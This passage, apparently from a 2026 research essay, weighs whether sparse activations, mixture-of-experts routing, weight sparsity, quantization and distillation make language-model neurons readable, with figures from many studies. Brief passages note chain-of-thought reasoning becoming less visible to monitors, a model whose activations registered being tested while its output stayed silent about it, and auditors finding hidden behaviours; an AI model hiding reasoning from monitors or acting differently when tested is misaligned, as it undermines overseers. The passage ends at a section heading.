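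Arora and colleagues also asked the instruction-tuned version of Llama for the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found 257 neurons with a substantial effect on the answer and picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions. These fell into six groups, including one for Texas and one for naming a capital. Suppressing the Texas group made the model name the capital of another state. On most of 50 similar questions, changing a single neuron made the model answer with the state instead of its capital.

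The descriptions are looser than those for the Sparse Transformer. One neuron in the group that promotes "Austin" has the description "words ending in 'un'", and one in the Dallas group responds mainly to Houston. The selection left out the other 234 neurons. Arora and colleagues acknowledge that a reasonably complete circuit still has too many neurons for a person to interpret easily, and they have since built tools that group and describe neurons automatically.

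Matching sparse autoencoders may also be a low standard. Korznikov and colleagues trained a sparse autoencoder on one layer of the Sparse Transformer, where they know the true units. They gave it the correct numbers of total units (8,192) and active units (8). It reconstructed the layer's output with an error of under 4%, but the average similarity between a true neuron's output weights and the closest unit it found was only 0.465, where 1 is an exact match. A transcoder reached 0.709. So an add-on tool can reproduce a layer's output fairly accurately and still identify the wrong units.

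Arora and colleagues' result therefore makes a sparse architecture less valuable, but still useful. Their method works well when a researcher has a particular behaviour in mind, because it traces backwards from a chosen output. It helps less when the researcher wants to know everything a model represents, including things that don't affect the next word. For that purpose, a complete list of 40 well-labelled active neurons would be much better than a list of hundreds of thousands of active ones.

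### Attention and the residual stream stay dense

Sparse feed-forward layers leave the rest of the model unchanged. In the Sparse Transformer, 40,960 neurons write into a residual stream with only 256 entries, so their outputs have to overlap. Elhage and colleagues expect superposition to be even stronger in the residual stream than among neurons, because no activation function gives its individual entries a special role. Takahashi and colleagues' results suggest that making the residual stream sparse carries a large penalty.

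Attention is also missing from the circuits. When Korznikov and colleagues set all but 11 neurons to zero, the model's 40 attention heads kept running. For the model to predict "eat" at the end of the sentence, some of those heads have to carry the information that Jack is hungry from the third word to the last. The circuit shows that the information arrives and how the model uses it, but not how the heads select it. Schug also leaves attention unchanged and regards it as equally important for interpretability.

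Even when few neurons matter, there are many connections between them. Arora and colleagues took the 1,000 neurons with the largest effect on verb choice and found that they had to keep about 100,000 of the connections between these neurons to preserve a little over 80% of the effect. Activation sparsity doesn't directly reduce this number, because a neuron that seldom fires can still have a nonzero weight to every entry of the residual stream. Weight-sparse training is meant to remove those weights.

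## What mixture-of-experts, quantization and distillation do for interpretability

At the end of 2028, most flagship models will probably still use mixture-of-experts and low-precision weights, so researchers will have to interpret such models whether or not anyone builds activation-sparse ones. The division into experts gives researchers a rough label for each block of neurons and an exact record of which blocks each token used. The neurons inside experts may also be easier to interpret than those of an equally good dense model, but this is less certain. Distillation probably makes neurons harder to interpret, and coarse quantization alters the features that researchers identified at full precision.

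### Labels for whole experts

In *The Expert Strikes Back*, Herbst, Wermter and Lee (2026) labelled every expert in 14 layers of three open models. For each expert, Google's Gemini 3 Flash wrote a one-sentence label from the 20 passages where the expert's output was largest. They scored the labels in much the same way as the descriptions of the Sparse Transformer's neurons, using ten passages that had activated the expert and ten that hadn't. Most experts scored above 0.8 on F1, a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms and equals 1 when there are none. Marking every passage as a match would score 0.67.

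Many of the labels are specific. One expert in OLMoE, a small open model, closes brackets in LaTeX code. Another, in Qwen3-30B-A3B, continues text about Iranian provinces and districts.

To check that the labels predict behaviour, Herbst and colleagues took 30 OLMoE experts and had Gemini write 20 test sentences for each from its label. In "We need to address the elephant in the room", for example, the expert should be active on "the" and promote "room". In most cases the expert was among the eight in its layer that contributed most to the target word, far more often than the 12.5% expected by chance. But OLMoE uses only 8 of the 64 experts in a layer for each token, so this may only mean that the router chose the expert. The control test is less convincing, because on sentences written for other experts the router left the expert out 80% of the time, less than the 87.5% expected by chance.

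The labels also describe only an expert's strongest activity. Each expert in Qwen3-30B-A3B processes an average of about 62,500 tokens in every million, but Gemini wrote its label from 20 passages. A good label can therefore miss much of what the expert does.

Ye, Yuan and Sharkey (2026) argue in *Polysemantic Experts, Monosemantic Paths* that individual experts are polysemantic and that researchers should study the sequence of experts a token passes through. They didn't test labels like those of Herbst and colleagues, and an expert can have one recognisable speciality while still processing many unrelated tokens, so the two papers disagree less than their titles suggest.

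### What routing reveals

A router computes each expert's score as a weighted sum of the entries in the token's vector, so we can work out exactly which part of the vector affects its choice. Suppose the vector is (2, 1, 5) and the scores of two experts are its first and second entries. The router picks the first expert, whatever the third entry is. Ye and colleagues split the vector in this way into a part that can affect the router's choice, here (2, 1, 0), and a part that can't, here (0, 0, 5), and the chosen expert receives both.

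They applied the split to six models with up to 106 billion parameters. In the middle layers, the part that affects routing contained little information about a token's language, identity or position. It also changed a lot from one layer to the next. A simple classifier could use it to predict the top-ranked expert in the same layer about 99% of the time, but the top-ranked expert in the next layer only about 35% of the time. Each layer therefore seems to sort tokens by a different property, and a path through several layers is more specific than the choice of expert in any single layer.

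Ye and colleagues grouped about 10 million tokens of English, Chinese and Spanish by each token's top expert in nine middle layers of GPT-OSS-20B. One group contained English and Chinese words for exhibitions, and another contained "cholesterol", "sugar" and the Spanish "grasa" (fat). Qwen3-30B-A3B routed colons along visibly different paths depending on whether they introduced a list, separated hours from minutes or marked a type in Python code.

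These groups are selected examples. For a fairer comparison, the researchers clustered the two parts of the vector separately and grouped tokens that fell into the same clusters in all nine layers. About 95% or more of the groups were interpretable for both parts. But ten tokens from a group based on the part the router can't use were nearly always the same token repeated, with an average of 1.1 distinct tokens, compared with 4.3 for groups based on the part it can use. So routing information seems to group different words by meaning.

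Developers can record which experts a model chooses for each token with almost no overhead. Qwen3-30B-A3B chooses 8 experts in each of 48 layers, so the record would hold 384 expert IDs per token. Unlike the units of a sparse autoencoder, these choices are certainly part of the model's own computation. But researchers can't compile a dictionary of every path a token could take through the experts, since even nine layers of 32 experts allow about 35 trillion paths with one expert per layer. They could instead look up which other tokens took the same path.

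Routing records also leave a lot out. A router can't use part of the vector, so information there has no effect on that layer's choice of experts, though it may affect later choices. Herbst and colleagues point out that a chosen expert may add almost nothing to the output. Ye and colleagues leave open whether changing the routing would change the model's behaviour in a controlled way. Neither paper tests whether routing differs when a model is deceiving its users, which would be the more important test for safety.

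### Neurons inside experts

Chaudhari, Nuer and Thorstenson (2025), in *Sparsity and Superposition in Mixture of Experts*, extended Elhage and colleagues' toy models of superposition to mixture-of-experts networks. They compared a dense network that had to store 100 features in 20 dimensions with networks that divided the same 20 dimensions among 4, 10 or 20 experts. Networks with more experts stored fewer features per dimension and had less superposition.

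The experts also stored features less accurately than the dense network, although the gap narrowed as the number of experts grew. In a smaller example, the dense network represented ten features and the experts only eight. Part of the reduction in superposition may therefore come from dropping features. Chaudhari and colleagues use "more monosemantic" to mean only that features overlap less, so a neuron can still respond to several features that don't overlap.

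Herbst and colleagues searched each of 12 real language models for the single neuron that best detected each of 58 concepts, such as a part of speech or a piece of LaTeX. In the mixture-of-experts models, one neuron often detected a concept nearly perfectly, while dense models usually needed several. OLMoE, which uses about 1 billion parameters per token, did better than a related dense model with 7 billion. Models that used a smaller share of their experts did best.

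However, the method favours models with many experts, for two reasons:

- **More candidates.** The reported score comes from the best expert in the best layer. Qwen3-30B-A3B has 6,144 experts to choose from, while a dense model has only a few dozen layers. Each concept had 5,000 sample tokens, of which an average Qwen expert would receive about 310 and use about 78 for testing. The best of thousands of scores from such small samples will be partly luck.
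- **Sorted tokens.** Each expert was tested only on tokens that the router had sent to it. If 95% of them are examples of the concept, a detector that always answers yes has an F1 of 0.97. Rebalancing the samples after routing would remove this advantage.

Both effects grow as a model has more experts and uses a smaller share of them. Herbst and colleagues attribute clearer neurons to the same trend, but they matched most models by active parameters, so their comparison doesn't show whether the trend holds at equal quality.

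A chess experiment comes closer to that. *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable* (Yang, Venhoff and colleagues, 2025) trained small language models on written records of games. Chess is suitable because researchers know what is on the board at every move. The coverage score measures how well the best single neuron detects each property of the board, and the reconstruction score measures how well the neurons together reveal the board.

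| Model | Prediction error | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dense, GELU | 0.213 | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Dense, ReLU | 0.215 | 0.312 | 0.581 |
| Mixture-of-experts, 2 of 8 active | 0.212 | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE-X, 2 of 8 active | 0.211 | 0.428 | 0.840 |

Ordinary experts scored clearly higher than the dense model at almost the same prediction error. Having more candidate neurons may again explain part of the gain, because the eight experts have 16,384 neurons in total and the dense layer has 4,096.

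Yang and colleagues' own design, MoE-X, uses ReLU inside the experts and a router that favours the experts predicted to have the fewest active neurons. ReLU cut the number of active neurons per token from about 4,091 to 166. ReLU alone raised reconstruction from 0.734 to 0.829 but left coverage about the same (0.424 before, 0.418 after). In the dense model, ReLU lowered both scores. Sparsity inside experts may therefore make a model easier to interpret, but the gain depends on the measure and the architecture.

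MoE-X was also trained on ordinary web text, at two sizes with 180 million and 555 million active parameters. A language model described 1,000 randomly chosen neurons. The test used to score these descriptions sampled weak and strong activations equally, which makes it stricter than the one used on the Sparse Transformer. The small model's neurons were about as easy to describe as sparse autoencoder units from GPT-2 Small, and the larger model's were easier.

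The more readable models were not consistently worse at predicting text. On one standard text collection, the smaller MoE-X had a higher (worse) perplexity than a model with ordinary experts, 19.42 against 18.36, but the larger MoE-X had a lower one, 14.78 against 15.43. This is the most encouraging result here for anyone who hopes efficient models will also be readable. But the models are tiny by current standards, and developers have no efficiency reason to choose experts for their sparsity.

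### Experts with one neuron each

Mixture-of-experts and top-k activation differ in how many neurons they switch on or off together. Yang and colleagues show that a mixture-of-experts layer computes exactly the same output as a single wide feed-forward layer in which all neurons of the unselected experts are set to zero. Smaller experts mean smaller blocks of neurons, and when each expert is a single neuron, the router selects neurons individually, as top-k activation does.

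He (2024), in *Mixture of A Million Experts*, built a layer at that end of the scale, called PEER. It has 1,048,576 experts of one neuron each and uses up to 128 of them per token. If neuron i has input weights u_i and output weights v_i, the layer computes

y = sum over the chosen neurons of g_i × A(u_i · x) × v_i

where g_i is the router's weight for that neuron. If the router ranked neurons by u_i · x and set every g_i to 1, this would be an ordinary top-k layer. PEER ranks them by a separate key for each neuron. As in Schug's gate, combining two short lists of scores avoids computing a million activations, but the router may choose a neuron that turns out to be nearly inactive. The Sparse Transformer never makes that mistake, because it computes every activation first.

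| Design | Neurons per expert | Experts used per token | Neurons used per layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 8,192 | 1 of 128 | 8,192 |
| Qwen3.5-397B-A17B | 1,024 | 10 of 512 | 10,240 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 512 | 8 of 256 | 4,096 |
| PEER | 1 | 128 of 1,048,576 | 128 |
| Sparse Transformer | 1 | 8 of 8,192 | 8 |

The table leaves out shared experts. Between the two Qwen models, the proportion of experts used falls from 3.1% to 2%, but the number of neurons used more than doubles. Developers are making routing sparser without getting closer to having only a few active neurons.

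One-neuron experts can be efficient to train. With the same training compute, He's PEER model had a lower perplexity (16.45) than a model with large experts (17.12) or a dense model (18.31), although only one of its layers used PEER. Their main drawback is the memory they use. With token vectors of 2,048 numbers, a million one-neuron experts have 4.3 billion parameters in every layer.

Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *MONET*, reduced the memory needed to store many experts so they could build a model with readable ones. Monet has 262,144 experts per layer but stores only 512 first halves and 512 second halves, and it forms each expert by pairing one of each. Every expert therefore shares its first half with 511 others. The software also computes all the halves for every token and gives the unchosen ones a weight of zero, so it does about as much arithmetic as a dense layer with the same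 number of stored parameters.

Monet comes in two versions that divide the experts differently. The better one, with 4.1 billion parameters, averaged 51.1% on eight benchmarks, compared with 52.0% for a dense model with 3.8 billion. With five worked examples in each prompt, the scores were 55.0% and 56.7%. Switching to Monet would slightly lower accuracy without reducing the amount of arithmetic, so only the interpretability could justify it.

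It isn't clear that Monet's experts are readable enough for that. The researchers labelled one of them "chemical compounds", and several of the passages that activate it most mention sulphur dioxide and similar substances, but others mention products called "Formula F1" and "Formula F2". In the chess experiment, Monet's two versions had coverage scores of 0.312 and 0.283 and PEER had 0.323, all below the dense model's 0.356. Yang and colleagues suspect that building experts or keys from shared parts prevents the experts from specialising independently. An earlier study of image models, *Multilinear Mixture of Experts* (2024), found that experts affected fewer classes of image as their number grew, so small experts can specialise in some settings.

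Features can also move from single experts into combinations of them. The LessWrong post *Interpretable by Construction* describes small models based on PEER and Monet, and says that single experts have not yet been shown to have one meaning. A commenter points out that one expert active alone could mean "dog", another alone "cat", and both together "bird". The post's author plans to check whether pairs of experts are active together more often than by chance. The same test would be useful for the Sparse Transformer.

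### What happened when a sparse layer was distilled

Korznikov and colleagues used their Sparse Transformer to watch polysemantic neurons form. The teacher was its middle layer, which has 8,192 neurons. The student was a dense layer with 1,024 neurons and no limit on how many could be active. They trained the student to reproduce the teacher's output. After 50,000 steps, its squared error was 7.8% of the variation in that output.

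They then measured how active each student neuron was, on average, when a given teacher neuron fired. If a student neuron's average is 3 and the averages of all student neurons add up to 30, it accounts for 10% of that teacher neuron's total. About 20 student neurons accounted for 80% of the total for a typical teacher neuron. In the other direction, about 150 teacher neurons accounted for 80% of a student neuron's total. The two numbers are consistent because the teacher has eight times as many neurons, and 20 × 8 is 160.

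For example, the four teacher neurons that most influence one student neuron have unrelated roles. One fires on "own" and promotes words for body parts, one fires on "they" and promotes verbs, one fires on "together" and promotes "again" or "in", and one fires on "upon" and promotes expressions of time.

Teacher neurons that often fired together tended to share student neurons, and the student's weights partly reflected this mixing. Korznikov and colleagues averaged the weights of the teacher neurons behind each student neuron, giving more influence to those with a larger share. The cosine similarity between this average and the student's real weights was about 0.60, compared with 0.15 when they shuffled the teacher neurons. A similarity of 0.60 means that the average accounts for only about 36% of the squared length of the student's weight vector.

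The figure of 150 probably overstates how many meanings a student neuron has. Eight teacher neurons fire at once, so a student neuron that responds to only one of them is also counted as responding to the other seven. The student is also narrower than the teacher and has no limit on active neurons. Training a narrow student with a limit, and a wide one without, would show which difference matters more.

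The experiment suggests that a small model that has to reproduce a larger one's behaviour will pack more features into each neuron. But in commercial distillation, the teacher is an ordinary model whose neurons are already polysemantic, and the student learns from its text or predictions, not from the output of one layer. The student can also lose rare abilities instead of packing them into its neurons. And the experiment doesn't compare distillation with training the same small model from scratch, so any loss of readability may come from the model's size alone.

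If developers did train a readable teacher, distilling it into a cheaper model would probably lose much of that readability. The teacher could still help researchers, because each of its neurons leaves a fairly concentrated trace in the student. Researchers could use a map between the two models to decide where to look in the student.

### Features after quantization

Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders on full-precision models, but developers often serve quantized ones. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested whether features survive quantization by running the original and quantized models on the same text and passing the activations of both through the same autoencoder. Duan counted a feature as surviving if its activity in the two models had a correlation above 0.9.

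| Bits per weight | Features surviving, Pythia-70M | Features surviving, Gemma-2-2B | Change in Gemma's perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 98% | 99% | +2.6% |
| 7 | 86% | 81% | −5.6% |
| 6 | 62% | 51% | +4.0% |
| 5 | 38% | 28% | +17.7% |
| 4 | 15% | 12% | +46.1% |

At 6 bits, nearly all the features that didn't survive were blurred, with correlations between 0.5 and 0.9. At 4 bits, more than half of Gemma's features fell below 0.5. Features that never fired strongly were the most fragile. At 6 bits, 5% of the weakest quarter of Gemma's features survived, compared with 92% of the strongest quarter.

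The 4-bit figures are probably much worse than they would be for the models that developers serve. Duan used simple rounding, with one scale for all the weights that feed each output, which raised Gemma's perplexity by almost half. NVIDIA's 4-bit format, which uses much finer scaling, preserved nearly all of Nemotron 3 Super's accuracy. Nobody seems to have run Duan's test on a model quantized that carefully.

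Duan's main warning is that rounding can change a model's features without noticeably worsening its perplexity, as happened at 7 bits. This is plausible, but the evidence is weaker than it looks because Gemma seems not to have been running normally in the test. Its perplexity was 459 before any rounding, and 46 when measured with longer context. Yang and colleagues report 36 on a similar text collection for GPT-2 Medium, a far smaller model, though the comparison is rough because the two models divide text into tokens differently.

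Other evidence is thin. *Interpreting the Effects of Quantization on LLMs* (2025) found that quantizing models to 8 or 4 bits hardly changed the number of dead neurons, but that count is weak evidence of what the other neurons represent. Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, studied pruning rather than quantization. They removed half the weights from most of the matrices in two models and found that autoencoders trained on the original models still worked almost as well as new ones. This is compatible with Duan's result, because an autoencoder can reconstruct activations well overall even if many of its individual features have shifted.

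Researchers can avoid much of the problem by studying the version of the model that developers serve. Rounded weights stay fixed just as the originals do, so researchers can train a sparse autoencoder directly on the quantized model, though this requires another training run. If they reuse an autoencoder trained on the full-precision model, they should first check that the features they rely on still have the same effects. Duan measured only correlations and leaves for later work whether steering and safety audits based on full-precision features still work after quantization.

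## Whether to argue for sparse models separately

Efficiency alone is unlikely to produce a flagship model with readable neurons by the end of 2028. Interpretability researchers could wait anyway, ask developers for readable models on safety grounds, improve the tools they use on ordinary models, or build small sparse models to test those tools on.

### Waiting for developers

Waiting has no downside, and a readable architecture that also saved money would have stronger commercial backing than any safety argument could give it. Models have also become more readable by accident before. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (Cammarata, 2026), an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, describes retraining InceptionV1, an early image model whose last layer had almost no interpretable neurons. The new version had the same size and training data but used architectural changes that engineers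 had developed to help deep layers learn. In that version, 99% to 100% of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret.

But those changes helped the network learn, while activation sparsity mainly saves computation. A developer who wants speed will tune sparsity for speed, and can drop it from the next model without consulting the researchers who rely on it, as Google seems to have done with Gemma 4. A 2% chance of a flagship with fewer than 100 active neurons per layer is too low to base plans on.

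### OpenAI's weight-sparse transformers

The most thorough attempt to build a readable language model uses very sparse weights but only mildly sparse activations. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) describes models trained at OpenAI in which nearly all the weights are zero. In the sparsest, about one weight in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron can read from and write to only a few entries of the residual stream, so spreading a concept over many neurons would use up connections that the model needs for other things.

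Training starts with a dense model. After every step, the software keeps the largest weights in each matrix and sets the rest to zero. It gradually lowers the number of weights it keeps over the first half of training. The software also keeps only one activation in four. Most of the models have eight layers and were trained on Python code that OpenAI's models generated.

To measure readability, Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks with two possible next tokens, such as closing a string with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that could still do it with every other unit frozen at its average value. Circuits in the sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many connections as those in a dense model with similar prediction error. Performance fell sharply when they removed only the circuit, so the model depends on it.

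The circuit for quotation marks has two neurons, one attention head and nine connections. One neuron fires on any opening quotation mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. The attention head uses the first neuron to find the mark and copies the second neuron's value to the end of the string, where that value determines which mark the model predicts. These components have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the other 32 are not used in this task.

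The circuit for closing lists is a better test of understanding, because it let the researchers predict a mistake. To decide between one closing bracket and two, an attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding tokens. Suppose each opening bracket counts as 1. A nested list with two opening brackets among 10 tokens averages 0.2, and a flat list with one averages 0.1. If the nested list grows to 40 tokens, its average falls to 0.05, so it looks flatter than the short flat list. As predicted, the full model closes long nested lists with too few brackets. Dense models of similar ability make the same mistake, so studying the sparse model revealed something about ordinary ones.

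Gao and colleagues chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and each took one person about a day of work. Some units still have several meanings. The list circuit and the related units left out of its description have about 1,500 connections to the rest of the model, and they doubt that anyone could trace the circuit without knowing the task in advance. They also haven't managed to scale the models beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them readable.

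### Whether single weights have a meaning

A circuit shows what a weight does in one task, but the same weight may do something else on other text. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) looked for weights that one short rule describes on all text. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and had Gemini 3 Flash write rules for when the weight matters. They then restored the weight only where a rule applied.

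Suppose removing a weight raises the prediction error by 0.010. If restoring the weight only where the rule applies cuts the rise to 0.002, the rule recovers 80% of the effect. If restoring it everywhere else cuts the rise to 0.009, that recovers only 10%. The score is the lower of 80% and 100% − 10%, which is 80%. A rule passes if it scores at least 75% and applies to no more than half of all tokens.

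In OpenAI's sparse model, 15% of the nonzero feed-forward weights tested had a short description that passed reliably on ten fresh samples of text. The figure was 9.6% for a sparse model trained on simple stories, 1.5% for its dense counterpart, and 0.4% for Pythia-70M, a small ordinary model. Weight sparsity clearly helps, but most of the weights tested in OpenAI's model still have no short, reliable description. Many of these weights hardly affect the output, which makes a description hard to test. Among the weights with the largest effects in the sparse models, roughly a quarter had a description that passed.

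### Why weight sparsity needs so much compute

Gao and colleagues estimate that their models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as dense models of comparable ability, both to train and to run. Some of this comes from the hardware. An H100 GPU can do about 989 trillion operations per second on dense blocks of numbers, but only about 60 trillion in the circuits that can handle scattered numbers. Skipping zeros therefore can't save time unless fewer than about one weight in 16 is nonzero. In practice, the researchers found it faster only when fewer than 1% of weights were nonzero.

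Training adds another problem, because choosing which weights to keep requires first computing an update for every weight, including those that are currently zero. This part of the work therefore stays dense, as do the optimizer's records for each weight.

The researchers who built these weight-sparse models see plenty of room for improvement, since many neurons die during training and their code doesn't yet use specialised kernels. But they conclude that weight-sparse models can never match dense ones in hardware efficiency and that developers won't be able to train readable frontier models this way, so they aren't asking anyone to adopt the method for a flagship model.

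In one of their side experiments, making activations somewhat sparse improved the trade-off between ability and circuit size, but making them very sparse worsened it. With sparse weights, a model could have more active neurons before they became polysemantic. A developer who combined sparse weights with sparse activations might therefore not need to limit each layer to eight active neurons.

Elhage and colleagues used SoLU to train a model with about 50 billion parameters. It is probably still the largest model with an architecture meant to make its neurons readable, but they were only slightly more readable than an ordinary model's.

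### What each request would cost a developer

Requests for readability range from nearly free to impossible. One way to compare them is to ask how much more training compute a developer would need to get back the lost quality. At 90% sparsity, for example, the version of Lomeli and colleagues' model with an ordinary gate predicts as well as a dense model about 7% smaller. To make up for that, a developer could train a model about 7% larger on 7% more data, which takes about 15% more compute. The table applies the same reasoning to other designs and assumes that the dense model would take three months to train:

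| Request | Training compute for equal quality | Length of the training run |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU-type activation function, no penalty | 1 to 1.08 times | 3 months, plus up to a week |
| 90% activation sparsity | 1.15 times | 3.5 months |
| About 30 active neurons per layer | 1.4 times | 4.3 months |
| 8 active neurons per layer, chosen by top-k | 3.4 times | 10 months |
| Weight sparsity | 100 to 1,000 times | 25 to 250 years |

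The first row ranges from no loss to a 0.36% rise in error. NVIDIA's use of squared ReLU in a 550-billion-parameter model makes no loss plausible, and Lomeli and colleagues measured the 0.36% rise after swapping the activation function partway through training. The third row uses the models by Cetin and colleagues, and the fourth uses the Sparse Transformer, assuming that feed-forward layers do 80% of the arithmetic.

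The figures in the middle rows are rough because they extrapolate from dense models with at most 6 billion parameters, and the fourth row extrapolates from a tiny model trained on children's stories. Mixture-of-experts models may also lose more performance. Making up for the loss in Meta's small test with eight experts would take about 2.4 times the compute. A larger model also costs more to serve for as long as customers use it.

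Only the first two requests seem realistic for a flagship model, and nobody has shown that either makes neurons much easier to read. The last three have better evidence of readability, or more closely resemble models that do, but would cost a developer far more. This tradeoff is the main weakness of arguing for sparse models now.

Researchers could still reasonably ask developers to choose an activation function that outputs exact zeros whenever it performs as well as a smooth one, and to publish how many neurons are active. With exact zeros, a list of the active neurons would account for everything the layer adds to the output. The list would be long, but software could search it.

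### Readable chains of thought as a precedent

Before they answer, reasoning models write a chain of thought, a series of intermediate steps in ordinary language. Developers trained models to do this because it improves the answers, but as a by-product, safety researchers can read some of the reasoning. In *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025), Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, including researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, urged developers to preserve this access. They asked them to measure how much the written reasoning reveals, publish the results and consider them when deciding how to train and release models.

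The appeal shows that researchers at rival companies can agree to defend a kind of transparency that nobody had planned. Its results are less encouraging, since developers now measure this transparency but measuring it hasn't stopped it from eroding. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) cites an OpenAI report that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning gives monitors less information than GPT-5.6 Sol's did. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

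A similar appeal for sparse neurons would be harder to make. Leading models already had readable chains of thought in 2025, so developers mostly had to avoid damaging them. Most flagship models don't have sparse activations, so developers would have to add them and accept some loss in quality. Reading these chains of thought had also helped researchers notice misbehaviour in capable models, whereas the best evidence for readable sparse neurons comes from a model trained on children's stories.

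The comparison fits NVIDIA best, because its Nemotron models already have activations that are exactly zero. Researchers could ask NVIDIA to keep squared ReLU, or at least to give notice before dropping it. They would first need to show that those zeros help them understand the models.

### What developers have paid for safety

Developers do sometimes make substantial sacrifices. In November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. By the estimates above, an extra six weeks of training would be roughly enough for a dense model with about 30 active neurons per layer.

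However, a delay happens once and doesn't make the finished model worse or more expensive to run. A less efficient architecture makes every token more expensive, and customers get a weaker model unless the developer compensates with extra training. Anthropic also delayed its training to work on known problems, while the benefit of sparse activations at that scale is a guess. The delay is evidence that a developer might give up a few weeks' worth of compute for readability, but only if researchers could show what the developer would gain.

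### Whether ordinary neurons are readable enough

Sparse architectures would matter much less if researchers could already interpret the neurons in ordinary models. Cammarata argues that they mostly can. In preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation) had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2% to 4% remained unexplained. Three years earlier, the OpenAI project that Cammarata started had found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and newer models, and disputes the evidence for superposition, including the neuron that responds to both cats and cars.

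The percentages depend on what counts as one job for a neuron, as Cammarata acknowledges. A neuron that responds strongly to the *Titanic* also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines. A researcher who looks only at strong activations would call it a *Titanic* neuron, but one who wants to know everything the neuron does to the output would have to study the weak activations too.

Goodfire's companion paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal et al., 2026), provides firmer tests. AI agents wrote descriptions of neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model. Using only a description, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Its simulation of the neuron's strong activations repaired 73% of the repairable damage from removing the neuron.

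Tigges and colleagues also set the weakest 92.2% of the neurons in the chosen experts to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. They call the effect modest, but judging by the trend in Lomeli and colleagues' much smaller dense models, it is about as harmful as making a model a quarter smaller. So the weak activations are important together, even if each one matters little.

*LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, LessWrong, 2026) repeated this test on 23 open models, allowing each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed per token fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest model has so many more neurons that the total number needed rose about twentyfold. It needed an average of about 4,600 neurons per layer. Even if each had a clear meaning, nobody could read the list for a single token without software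 to summarise it. A sparse architecture would still have the advantage of a shorter list.

How researchers read a neuron also matters. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, an Anthropic Fellows Program project, Shone and Dunlap (2026) looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B responds both to John the Ripper, a program that cracks passwords, and to mentions of whoever wrote the Bible's fourth Gospel. These inputs look unrelated, but the neuron promotes the word "John" in both cases. In the cases they sampled, neurons added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

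Their second paper, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), tests whether this is useful for safety. Using neurons to detect harmful text worked better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Using them to steer a model's behaviour worked about as well as trained methods, and they also helped an auditor find hidden behaviours in fine-tuned models. Ordinary neurons are evidently good enough for some practical work.

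Other tools don't need readable neurons. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a method that trains two copies of a model together. One turns a residual-stream vector into a written description, and the other tries to rebuild the vector from that description alone. Anthropic used this method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before release and found cases where the model's activations represented the situation as a test but its output didn't mention this.

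Training rewards these descriptions for helping to rebuild the vector, which doesn't guarantee that they are true, so the researchers checked their findings with other methods. The technique requires no change to the model's architecture, and developers can use it on the models they are about to release. Simpler tools are improving as well. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe an improved lens that reads concepts from a model's middle layers with one matrix multiplication per layer.

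### Small sparse models as test beds

Researchers seldom have a known right answer to check such tools against. A small sparse model can supply one. In the Sparse Transformer, transcoders recovered the true neurons better than sparse autoencoders did. Korznikov and colleagues found the same ranking when they halved or doubled the number of active units, and when they tried two newer autoencoder designs. A five-layer model was enough to get this result, and no developer had to change anything.

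Test beds can also isolate problems that readable neurons wouldn't solve. In *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model*, Turner, Wu and Batson (2026) trained a one-layer transformer to study connections that exist only because many units share a narrow residual stream. Two units can appear strongly connected although the connection does nothing useful for the model. Such connections would confuse researchers even if every neuron had a single meaning.

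Gao and colleagues also want to link a sparse model to an existing dense one. They train the sparse model alongside bridges that translate each layer's activations between the two models. The training aims to match the dense model's predictions even when a run starts in one model and finishes in the other. A researcher can then find a readable unit in the sparse model, change it, and translate the change into the dense model.

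They tried this with four-layer models. Changing the sparse model's unit for quotation mark type made the dense model much more likely to close a double-quoted string with a single quotation mark. A second test, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, showed a weaker effect. These demonstrations are encouraging but very small.

For frontier models, they suggest training a linked sparse model only on a narrow kind of text that matters for safety, such as cases of deception or refusal. They would also like a series of readable models up to the ability of GPT-3. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 operations to train, by OpenAI's published figure, so a sparse equivalent might need between 3 × 10^25 and 3 × 10^26. Modern training methods would reduce that, but only a large developer could train such a model. A developer could agree to this more easily than to a sparse flagship, because its products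 would stay the same.

The main risk is that small sparse models have more distinct concepts than frontier models, so a tool that finds the units of the Sparse Transformer might still fail on a frontier model. If a tool can't find those units, though, researchers have good reason to distrust it elsewhere.

### What interpretability teams now want

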